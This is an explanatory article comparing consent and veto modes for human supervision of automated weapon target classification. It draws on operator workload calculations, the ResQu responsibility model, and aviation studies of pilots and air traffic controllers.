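# Approving or Vetoing a Machine's Target Classification: Operator Workload and Meaningful Human Control

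## What it means to approve or veto a machine's target classification

In automated target classification, software assigns a label such as "hostile missile" or "friendly aircraft" to something that appears in sensor readings or other data. Air defence crews have worked with it for decades because a missile can arrive before people could identify it from raw radar returns. Armed forces now also apply it to drone video and to databases of people and buildings. When a label can lead to an attack, they commonly have a person supervise the software in one of two modes. In consent mode, the system acts on its classification only after the person approves. In veto mode, it acts unless the person stops it within a set time. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call these modes management by consent and management by exception.

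### One radar track, from detection to firing

In a hypothetical case, a radar guarding an airfield detects an object 60 kilometres away, closing at one kilometre per second, so the crew has a minute before it arrives. Software joins the successive echoes into a track, a running record of position, height, speed and heading. It compares the track with stored profiles and sends a radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, but receives no reply. Ten seconds after detection, the operator's screen shows the label "hostile missile" and a recommendation to launch an interceptor. The interceptor has to leave by second 35 to meet the object at a safe distance, so the operator has 25 seconds to respond.

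Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The radar's detection is acquisition, building the track is analysis, the label and the recommendation are both part of decision selection, and the launch is the action. A person can intervene at several points in this sequence. The operator might have to confirm the label before the software recommends anything, or might see the label and recommendation together and rule on the launch. If the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight, they have a last chance to stop the engagement after second 35. Somebody also made some of the decisions before the object appeared, by choosing the stored profiles, the area to defend and the battery's operating mode.

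Suppose the operator does nothing, perhaps because another track has taken all their attention or because they cannot decide. When second 35 passes, the system launches the interceptor under veto but not under consent. Consent may therefore lose the airfield if the object is a missile, while veto may kill the pilot if it is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. An operator who reaches a judgement in time and acts on it gets the same result in either mode. The choice of mode matters when the operator reaches no judgement in time, because it determines in advance which of these mistakes the system could make.

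The veto window is the time between the system announcing an action and executing it. In the imagined battery, it lasts at most 25 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe a simulator in which one operator supervised four armed drones. In its most automated version, a box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the software armed or fired a weapon, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could use it to cancel the action. The windows for the four drones can overlap, and each second the operator spends on one drone leaves less time for the others.

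### Levels 5 and 6

Most writing on the subject places the two modes on a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Sheridan later recalled in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers the person a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. From level 7 up the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all. At level 7 it always does so, at level 8 only on request, at level 9 only if it determines that it should, and at level 10 never.

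Consent and veto are in the middle of the scale. In the condensed wording that most later authors use, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Cummings and Mitchell match management by consent to level 5 and management by exception to level 6.

The 1978 wording of level 6 made adequate time part of the definition. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the original three-page table, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". A two-second veto window would hardly meet that definition, but it would meet the condensed one, which gives the human only a restricted time to veto. The paper also notes that the original table lists no "stop" function for the human at this level.

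They also recovered the table's title, which confined the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". An air defence engagement has several steps, and each can have its own level. Software may detect, track and label an object without human involvement, while the launch requires human approval. A defence ministry could then truthfully say that a human approves every shot, even though nobody has checked any of the labels. We can therefore learn very little from one number for a whole weapon system. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objects to the scale more broadly because it puts automation and human control at opposite ends of one line, when a good design can have a great deal of both. Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorts data-analysis software by the ten levels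 and finds only five of them in use.

Policy documents and news reports use looser terms. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, which is level 5. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. This is closest to level 6, but the term is also used for a supervisor who is not told about individual shots and can only switch the system off.

Human-factors researchers use a third phrase, "out of the loop", which can apply to either kind of operator. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) apply it to anyone whose task is to "accept or reject the actions of a computer controller", because they no longer do the work themselves and so lose track of it. An operator who approves every launch can therefore be out of the loop in this psychological sense even though policy counts them as in it.

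### Accepting the label and authorising the attack

Correctly identifying the object on the screen as a hostile missile answers a question of fact, but the decision to fire on it is still a matter of law, orders and judgement. An aircraft that the software correctly labels as hostile may be turning for home or flying over a town where the wreckage would fall on houses, or a commander may have ordered the battery to hold fire. Inagaki makes the same distinction in general terms, between diagnosing a situation ("what is going on") and selecting an action.

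In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, for example, the software fired when a drone with its weapon armed had reached its designated target within the scheduled time. Superiors occasionally removed a target from the list and announced this in a text chat. Every condition the software checked was then still met, but the attack was no longer authorized. Only an operator who had read the message and connected it with the red box could know this.

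Many interfaces use a single button for accepting the machine's classification and for deciding to act on it. When the collision-avoidance system in a civil aircraft issues the instruction "climb, climb, climb", pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and a pilot who does so also accepts the software's diagnosis that a collision is coming. Similarly, clicking "engage" on a weapons console records agreement both that the target is what the label says and that it should be attacked. If the operator considered only one of these questions, the click does not show which one.

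Merging the decisions on the label and the attack has a real advantage, because two prompts take longer than one and, in the imagined engagement, would have to share 25 seconds. But a designer who merges them has to make sure that the evidence for the label is still on the screen when the operator decides on the attack.

### What the operator needs

An operator can press a button without checking anything, so having a button is weak evidence that anyone checked the classification. To check it, the operator first needs enough time for that particular target, after attending to other duties. The operator also needs evidence that does not come from the classifier. Someone who sees only the words "hostile missile" has no grounds to agree or disagree, and an operator who approves whatever the screen shows will repeat the software's mistakes. A flight plan, a voice on the radio or a second sensor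 could reveal that the target is a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Understanding the system helps the operator know when to look for such evidence. A crew who know that the software treats a missing radio reply as a sign of hostility will be more suspicious of the label.

The operator also needs the authority to refuse. If a commander punishes every mistaken refusal but never a mistaken approval, the operator will learn to approve. Inagaki describes pilots as free to disregard a collision advisory when they are sure it is wrong, and a weapons operator needs some equivalent freedom. Last, the stop command must reach the weapon before launch, over a working link, from a control the operator can find quickly.

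Workload is the demand that a task puts on an operator. Researchers measure it by asking operators to rate it, by adding a second task and seeing how well they keep that up, or by logging the share of time they are busy (utilisation). A high workload leaves less attention for each target, but a very low one is also risky because people who mostly watch grow bored and miss things.

Situation awareness is how well the operator perceives what is happening, understands it and foresees what comes next. An operator can do one of these well and another badly. The operator at the airfield may see the track and understand that it is approaching, but not foresee that a friendly patrol is due back along the same line in the next minute. Kaber and Endsley measured situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking participants what was going on.

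Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In targeting, its most serious result is an error of commission, a wrong action taken because the machine proposed or began it, such as firing on an aircraft that should have been spared. The absence of a warning from a machine can mislead people in the same way. Kaber and Endsley cite an airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set, killing all but one of those aboard. The crew relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and did not check the settings by hand.

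### Meaningful human control

The standard that such checks should meet is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people, and not machines alone, must have real and informed control over the use of force. The phrase goes back to a 2013 policy paper on the British approach to unmanned systems, published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and is named after the treaty article obliging states to review new ones. The paper called on the British government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds the paper's usage confusing in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), because the phrase first names something a government should commit itself to and soon afterwards serves as a test for weapons that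 the government should not develop. By May 2014 the phrase had become a term of art in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

Its authors never claimed that the phrase was self-explanatory. In Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) they call it a placeholder for the recognition that some human control is necessary and that its limits still need working out. They would accept "sufficient" or "adequate" instead, though they think "meaningful" brings in a concern for human dignity that "sufficient" does not. They list four areas in which people exercise control:

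- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Much of this restates in legal terms what the operator at the airfield needs. Article 36 also asks what else, including people, might match the "target profile", the set of data that the system treats as the sign of a target. This question arises well before any track appears. The organisation sets no threshold for sufficient control and says that it does not mean absolute control. Governments and scholars have since disagreed over whether "meaningful human control" is a moral principle, an operational test or a way to secure compliance with existing law.

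The third item on the list is hard to apply to the choice between consent and veto, because it requires judgement as well as a chance to intervene. A veto window provides the chance, but whether operators use it to judge the target depends on their workload and habits. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) warn that under consent operators "must always be in the loop", and that the stream of requests may saturate them. With a veto, operators have less to do but are more likely to let a wrong proposal through. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider a veto effective for shutting down a reactor that is close to going critical, but potentially dangerous in military command because command decisions are uncertain. The consequences of a mistake probably matter too, since a needless shot, unlike a needless shutdown,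 cannot be reversed.

An operator who faces hundreds of approval requests, nearly all of them correct, can fall into approving by reflex, without judging the target. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial processes "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". But when approval is required, someone must at least act before the weapon fires. When the operator only has a veto, the weapon can fire without any action from the operator. This lets one person cover more targets, but the weapon may fire at something no one has judged. The system's log may not show that this has happened, because a target that the operator examined and let pass and one that the operator never looked at both appear as a window that closed without a veto.

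## How the two modes divide effort and error: a worked calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how many targets might go unjudged in each mode, and at what cost. Take one operator who supervises software that proposes an attack with every classification. Every input here is an assumption, chosen to keep the sums easy and not to describe a real system:

- the software makes 120 classifications an hour
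- 5% of them are wrong, which is 6 an hour
- a proper check takes 40 seconds and catches 80% of the wrong ones
- the operator never rejects a correct classification
- the operator can be busy for at most 70% of the hour, or 2,520 seconds

Checking every target would take 80 minutes per hour, so some have to go unchecked. The operator can check 63 in 2,520 seconds. If these are chosen at random, about three are misclassified, and the operator misses an average of 0.6 of those errors. The result for checked targets is the same in both modes.

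The modes differ in what happens to the other 57, of which about 54 are correct and 3 are wrong. Under consent they lapse, so only the 0.6 wrong attacks an hour get through, but the force also loses the 54 correct ones. Under veto all 57 go ahead, and about 3.5 wrong attacks an hour get through. With no operator there would be 6, so the veto prevents fewer than half.

At a 5% error rate, consent gives up 19 correct attacks for each wrong one it prevents among the unchecked targets. Consent is therefore the better choice if a wrong attack is more than 19 times as bad as a missed correct one. A crew defending a city against missiles might well judge that a wrong attack is not that much worse. If the targets are buildings that could be attacked tomorrow instead of today, a missed attack matters much less, so the case for consent is stronger.

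An operator who watches 54 good requests expire every hour will be under pressure to speed up. Suppose the operator spends 21 seconds on each of the 120 requests, which takes the same 2,520 seconds, and detection falls to 40%. No requests expire, but 3.6 wrong attacks get through. Hurried consent does no better than the veto, although the log would show a human approval for every attack. Officers who worked on Israeli targeting in Gaza have described reviews about this short.

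This comparison is sensitive to how quickly accuracy falls as checks get shorter. If the 21-second check caught 42% of errors, the hurried operator would do as well as the careful one with a veto. If it caught 60%, only 2.4 wrong attacks would get through, and hurrying would be the better policy. The 40% detection rate is a guess, and actual rates have to come from experiments.

### Where the 70% comes from

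The ceiling on busy time comes from Cummings and Guerlain (2007), who had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were much worse with 16 missiles, and the researchers concluded that 70% utilisation predicts a significant decline. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* that Schmidt found something similar in air traffic control in 1978, when average delays rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy.

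Queueing helps explain this, because requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and an operator with little spare time takes a long time to clear the backlog. In the textbook model of a queue with random arrivals and a fixed 40-second check, a request waits an average of 47 seconds before its check begins if the operator is busy 70% of the time, and three minutes if the operator is busy 90% of the time.

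The 70% threshold is a rule of thumb, and there are good reasons not to rely on it heavily. An average over a session hides the pattern of work within it. Lee and colleagues point out that 70% over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and one 6-minute break, or two 7-minute spells of work, each with a 3-minute break. In their experiment, 28 people with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. Errors rose roughly in a straight line, from about 28% of decisions when participants had been busy a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy 90% of the time, with no jump at 70%. But the experiment measured utilisation over intervals of less than five minutes, so a threshold could still exist for longer sessions.

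Utilisation also lumps together different kinds of work, so a minute spent comparing two sensor images counts the same as a minute spent clicking through menus. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, repeat the 70% figure but call utilisation a gross measure for this reason.

The worked example doesn't depend much on the exact ceiling. If the operator could be busy 90% of the time without losing accuracy, they would check 81 targets. About 2.8 wrong attacks would then get through under veto, and 37 correct attacks would still be lost under consent.

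### Changing the assumptions

The table gives hourly results for the original case and four variations. The veto loses no correct attacks in any of them.

| Case | Wrong attacks under consent | Correct attacks lost under consent | Wrong attacks under veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 random targets checked for 40 seconds | 0.6 | 54 | 3.5 |
| All 120 checked for 21 seconds | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 63 most doubtful targets checked for 40 seconds | 1.0 | 56 | 2.0 |
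| Too little time for any check | 0 | 114 | 6.0 |
| 0.5% of classifications wrong, 63 random checks | 0.06 | 57 | 0.35 |

The third row assumes that the operator can tell which cases look doubtful, and that the 63 most doubtful contain five of the six errors. Under the veto, wrong attacks fall from 3.5 to 2.0. Consent gets slightly worse on both counts, because the operator spends the hour on the requests most likely to be wrong while good ones expire. If the operator approves the other 57 without checking them, consent works as a veto that takes more clicks, with the same 2.0 wrong attacks and no lapses.

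Sorting also takes time. A five-second glance at each of the 120 targets would use 600 seconds and leave enough time for 48 proper checks. With a veto, sorting helps only if those 48 targets contain more than half of the errors. That depends on what marks a case as doubtful. If it is the software's own confidence score, the operator will skip errors with high scores, which may well include the friendly jet with a broken transponder.

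The fourth row shows the effect of very short deadlines. A 25-second window, like the one at the imagined airfield, is too short for a 40-second check but long enough for a 21-second one, so at best the operator gets the result in the second row. In a 15-second window even the hurried check is too long, so neither mode allows any real checking. A veto operator who will not stop attacks blindly then prevents none of the six errors, while a consent operator who will not approve attacks blindly approves none, and the force loses all 114 correct attacks.

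A window longer than a single check may still be too short when alerts overlap. Suppose two alerts appear ten seconds apart, each with a 60-second window, and each check takes 40 seconds. If the operator starts on the first alert immediately, the second has waited 30 seconds by the time the first check is done. The second check then ends 70 seconds after its alert appeared, ten seconds too late.

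Cummings and Mitchell studied waiting of this kind with their simulator of four armed drones. They started from an existing formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle, NT/IT + 1, where NT is how long a vehicle can be left alone and IT is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle ten drones. They added waiting time (WT) to the denominator, which gives NT/(IT + WT) + 1. With two minutes of waiting, the same operator can handle only four.

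Some of that waiting is time in the queue, and some is time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. When Cummings and Mitchell put waiting times from their experiment into the formula, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because of problems going unnoticed. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated version that used management by exception, where queues should hardly matter. If the operator in the worked example lost 36% of their checks, they would complete about 40 instead of 63, and 4.4 wrong attacks an hour would get through under veto. The two capacities are not quite the same, so this is only an indication, but it suggests that 63 is optimistic for an operator who has to notice each alert before checking it.

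### When errors are rare

A better classifier makes both modes safer. If only 0.5% of classifications are wrong, the conditions in the last row of the table produce about one wrong attack every three hours under veto and one every 16 hours under consent. However, the number of correct attacks that consent prevents for each wrong one rises to 199 among the unchecked targets.

That row assumes the operator still catches 80% of the errors they check. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments tell signals from noise, gives a reason to doubt this even for a fully attentive operator. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply it to a person aided by a weapon's classifier. Their model represents the operator's own evidence about an object as a value on a scale. Targets score higher on average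 than harmless objects, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the operator cannot tell the groups apart.

The operator also needs a threshold for deciding to fire. It is usually expressed as a ratio, β: how many times likelier the evidence must be if the object is a target than if it is harmless. The ratio that gives the best results on average is

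β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

where P is the probability that the object is a target. The V terms are the values of the four possible outcomes: sparing a harmless object (TN), attacking it (FP), attacking a real target (TP) and missing one (FN). The second bracket therefore compares the stakes of being right about a harmless object with the stakes of being right about a target. Once the software has labelled something a target, P becomes the share of such labels that are correct. The better the software, the less evidence the operator should require before agreeing.

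In the worked example P is 0.95. If the operator has a d′ of 2 and a wrong attack matters 19 times as much as a missed target, then β is 1 and the operator catches 84% of the errors they check. They also reject 16% of the correct labels they check, whereas the original assumptions ruled out any such rejections. Over 63 checks, these rejections would prevent another nine or ten correct attacks an hour in either mode.

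If the error rate falls to 0.5% while the operator's eyesight and values stay the same, the best β drops to about 0.1. The operator then rejects only 1.5% of correct labels but catches just 43% of the wrong ones. Objects that look a little odd are now nearly always real targets, so it makes sense to accept their labels. Boredom could lower detection further. The calculation also assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the software's. If it isn't, the operator will do worse than the formula implies.

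### Measuring the operator's contribution

If sensible operators defer more as the software improves, one can ask how much they still contribute to the outcome. Douer and Meyer built the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, to put a number on this. It follows information through four stages, for the machine and the human in parallel. The machine acquires measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), analyses them (Yₐ) and selects an action (Yₛ). The human's variables are X₁ to Xₘ, Xₐ and Xₛ. The action finally carried out is Z. The human's share of causal responsibility is

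Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value of a variable. The denominator is the uncertainty about what the combined system will do. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once you know everything the machine measured, concluded and chose, and it must come from the human. A score of 0 means the machine's variables fully determine the outcome, and a score of 1 means they have no bearing on it.

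For a weapon that labels objects either "target" or "noise", the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label and Z is whether the weapon fires. Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets and the operator departs from the two labels equally often, so that H(Z) is one bit. An operator who follows 90% of the labels scores 0.47, and one who follows 98% scores 0.14. An operator who always follows them scores 0, because anyone who knew the labels could predict every decision, even though the operator may have the final say over every shot.

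In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, targets make up 20% of the objects, and human and machine sensitivities range from 0.6 to 3. They assume that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same outcomes as its designers. The human's responsibility is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally good, the human's share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because there is little reason to follow a poor classifier. The share also rises when the human's and machine's thresholds reflect very different weightings of the two kinds of mistake. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ more than tenfold.

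The paper concludes that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading because they do not ensure that the human has any real influence. A rule can assign the operator a duty that the system's design prevents them from performing.

However, a low score does not prove poor supervision. An operator who carefully checks every label and finds them all correct scores 0, the same as one who accepts them all without looking. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 1. The model measures how far the human's decisions depart unpredictably from the machine's. Judging meaningful control also requires knowing whether those departures were improvements.

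### Tests of the model

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) checked the predictions against behaviour. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed a classifier's output. The researchers set the overlap between long and short rectangles so that a student's sensitivity was either 1 or 2.3. Each student worked with two classifiers, one at each of these sensitivities.

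In three of the four combinations, the measured contribution was within 13 percentage points of the prediction. The exception was the weaker students with the better classifier, who contributed 46% instead of the predicted 12% because they overestimated their own ability. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, lower than the classifier's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to copy it. This result counts against treating more human influence as better control. However, the students were doing a simple task for small rewards, and someone deciding whether to kill may have other reasons to resist a machine's advice.

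Saad and Meyer later extended the model in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* to account for how the automation's role is presented to users, and compared its predictions with the behaviour of 400 participants in an aided detection task. Presentation could matter for the choice between consent and veto, since both give the operator the same label but frame the decision differently.

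*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for investigating a single past event, because an average over many decisions is little help in judging one shot. The first shows whether the operator's final estimate of the situation was closer to what the system's information alone implied or to what their own observations alone implied. The second compares the chosen action with the best one available on the information the operator had. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score closer to 0. An investigator could therefore find that an operator contributed little information but still acted reasonably. Where the system decided and acted entirely by itself, as when a car brakes without the driver's involvement, Douer and Meyer put the human's contribution at zero.

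### What the score leaves out

Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, which is the omission that matters most for the choice between consent and veto. They find that the two modes can give the same responsibility score, because the same flow of information describes both. This holds if the operator decides on every object. In the worked example, the operator makes no decision on 57 of the 120 objects, and those 57 account for the whole difference between the modes. Under the model, an expired veto window would count as the operator's decision to fire, even if the operator was looking at another screen.

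The paper acknowledges that its model ignores time and suggests adding limits on how quickly a person can process information. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) provides one relevant tool, which compares the distribution of people's response times with and without an aid instead of relying on accuracy or average speed alone. The model also assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently during measurement. Learning and fatigue both violate this assumption, and a long shift at a weapons console probably involves fatigue.

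Finally, ResQu covers only causal responsibility, the human's share in producing the outcome. It does not measure role responsibility (the duties someone has been given), legal responsibility (liability) or moral responsibility (blame). Douer and Meyer note that a court might hold an operator fully liable for a death that the operator had almost no ability to prevent. A low ResQu score could be part of that operator's defence, but it would not settle whether the operator should have refused the job, or whether a commander was wrong to give one person 120 targets an hour.

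## Airline pilots and air traffic controllers: early tests of consent and exception

The worked example assumes that an operator who has time to check will check properly and then act on the result. In the 1990s, aviation researchers studied airline pilots and air traffic controllers supervising climbs, descents and changes of route, and found reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Billings's distinction

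Billings (1991) distinguished management by consent from management by exception in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of NASA guidelines for people who design, buy and fly airliners. By then an airliner could fly most of its route without help from the crew. Accident rates were level or falling, but some crashes had happened while the automation was working as designed, in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. Billings wanted pilots to stay involved enough to notice when a mode was unsafe.

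Billings's form of consent required the pilot's agreement only before a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. The first example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings's management by exception was looser than a veto with a fixed time window, because it had no countdown and did not require the automation to announce each action in advance.

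Billings saw advantages in consent because it would show pilots what the system was about to do and give them a chance to stop it. It might also help with boredom on long ocean crossings, when even good pilots get tired or start thinking about something else. But the consent had to be informed, and Billings thought more research was needed on how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". Extra confirmations that only prove the pilot is awake would not help, because pilots would resent them and work around them. Billings also expected "smart" decision-making systems to arrive in cockpits, and saw a consent requirement as one way to limit their influence while people learned how far to rely on them.

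Pilots and controllers supervising automation do a job similar to that of an operator reviewing a machine's target classifications. In both settings, software proposes or begins an action, and a person with limited time has to compare it with what they know and what they want to happen. In his later book *Aviation Automation* (1997), Billings traces the main problems to automation that is complex, tightly interconnected, independent and opaque, and finds the same problems in other fast-changing fields. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), Wesley Olson, then a US Air Force major, extended the lessons to "all current and future highly automated military systems".

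### What pilots said they wanted

Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. They moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. For a crew facing an incoming missile, this reasoning supports exception because there is very little time, but it also supports consent because so much is at stake.

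The survey is weak evidence that consent works, since people can prefer a mode they use poorly. About 78% of the pilots said automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson reports that more than 75% of the problems with overriding came from having to reprogram the system, and the rest from taking manual control. A weapons operator may similarly find it easy to stop an attack but hard to correct one, for instance by moving the aim point.

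### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots could give informed consent. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents and respond to a series of clearances, which are controllers' instructions permitting an aircraft to change its route, height or speed. The researchers planted a different conflict in each descent that the pilots should have noticed and either refused or corrected.

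Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, sort such conflicts into two groups. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong because it breaks a regulation, clashes with another limit on the flight, or is impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly, doing less or more than the pilot expects or doing the job in an unexpected way.

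The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

When a pilot enters a new landing runway in the Boeing 757's flight computer, for example, the computer also deletes all the stored altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But sometimes the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway and still expects the pilot to follow them. The pilot agreed only to the runway change, and Olson reports that pilots often fail to notice the deletion.

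Olson explains this by the way pilots monitor highly automated aircraft. They no longer scan all the instruments, but check the displays where they expect a change. This works fairly well if the automation does too little, because the pilot is looking at the display where the change is missing. If the automation does too much, the expected change appears, and the extra action shows up somewhere the pilot has no reason to look. Similarly, an operator who approves an attack on one vehicle could see the right vehicle highlighted but not notice that the software has also selected a heavier weapon.

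In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. The just over 75% who caught it fall slightly short of the 80% of errors that a proper check catches in the worked example, although opening a page is not the same as making a 40-second check.

One clearance told pilots to descend to an altitude that was above them. Pilots whose system loaded clearances from a digital link straight into the flight computer and autopilot settings were less likely to notice the error. When the aircraft climbed, they were also slow to correct it, because they had lost track of their current altitude. They had not needed to know it to approve the clearance. Some tried to correct what they took to be an autopilot fault.

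Besides time pressure, Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation as factors that made detection worse. The effect of low trust is surprising, since one would expect distrust to make pilots check harder, but perhaps those who distrusted the system had used it less and knew less about what it would do. The study also varied whether displays used text or graphics, but Olson does not list this as a factor. Olson also criticizes the feedback pilots received, because the automation did not show its goals and actions well enough for them to notice a conflict they were not already expecting.

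Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the digital link system than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. If the same holds for weapons operators, a test at the end of training would overstate how well they would perform a year later.

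Hahn and Hansman (1992), however, found that automatic loading may be better than manual programming for catching errors. In *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, they had a small sample of pilots check amended clearances. They think pilots who don't have to type can concentrate on what the new clearance means for the rest of the flight. This is compatible with Olson's finding, because a pilot may understand the route better while knowing less about the aircraft's current altitude. Likewise, an operator who doesn't have to build a radar track might have more time to ask whether an attack is lawful, but be slower to notice that the track is wrong.

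### The controllers' dilemma

The second assumption in the worked example was that an operator who has checked a case then acts on it. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this step in air traffic control. At the time, aviation planners were proposing to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other. Controllers would stop directing each aircraft and intervene only in exceptional situations.

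Since no such system existed, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in one. They brought together a pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average. They gave the group mock pages from future rulebooks to prepare them, then asked them to resolve each incident on a still picture of a radar screen, with no hard time limit.

In the incident they describe most fully, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after announcing a climb. Its last reported height was 33,000 feet, but it could have been at 37,000. Nobody knew whether it would continue to its home base or divert to the nearest suitable airport.

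One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft at once and space them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might need twice the necessary spacing. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance would flood the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft could make things worse, because nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would help little because the controllers could not say where the silent aircraft was heading. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything without all the facts, and another suggested that the incoming crews could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

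Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so must restrict many of them on little evidence. This slows traffic and adds to the controller's workload, and pilots who see no danger may resist. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves less time to use it, and the controller must then take close control of a few aircraft while the situation is getting worse. Dekker and Woods argue that training and experience cannot remove this dilemma. They also doubt that controllers would learn when to step in, because early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed. Controllers may gradually start waiting longer, until a near miss frightens them into acting early again.

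An alarm does not settle when the controller should take over, because someone still has to decide when it should sound. An early alarm flags many cases that would have resolved themselves, while a late one leaves the controller to take over when things are already going wrong. Dekker and Woods would prefer automation that continuously shows how much it is having to do to keep the situation under control, so that the controller can start asking questions before a takeover is necessary.

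They also distinguish an anomaly, something unusual in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is handling the process will not cope. At the imagined airfield, the missing radio reply is an anomaly. To use the veto well, the operator must also judge whether the software is misreading that silence.

The study used only four controllers and a still picture, so it could not measure how often supervisors intervene too late. Its value is in the reasoning it recorded. The result is more worrying in one respect because the controllers had no time limit and still could not agree on what to do.

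The worked example assumed that a completed check had the same result in both modes. The controllers' behaviour suggests that this overstates the veto's effectiveness. Suppose that the operator is only doubtful about a quarter of the errors they would have caught, and that a doubtful operator does nothing. Wrong attacks stay the same under consent but rise from 3.5 to 4.1 an hour under veto. However, doubts about correct targets would increase the number of correct attacks lost under consent.

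Consent tends to fail when the operator agrees to something without understanding all of it. A veto can fail even after the operator has noticed a problem, because the action continues while they look for enough evidence to justify stopping it.

### From flight paths to targets

The controllers supervised aircraft flown by other people, without a veto window, and had to notice problems and decide how to respond on their own. A weapon system that displays each planned attack with a cancel button gives its operator a much simpler choice. The operator must still choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long, but only within the veto window.

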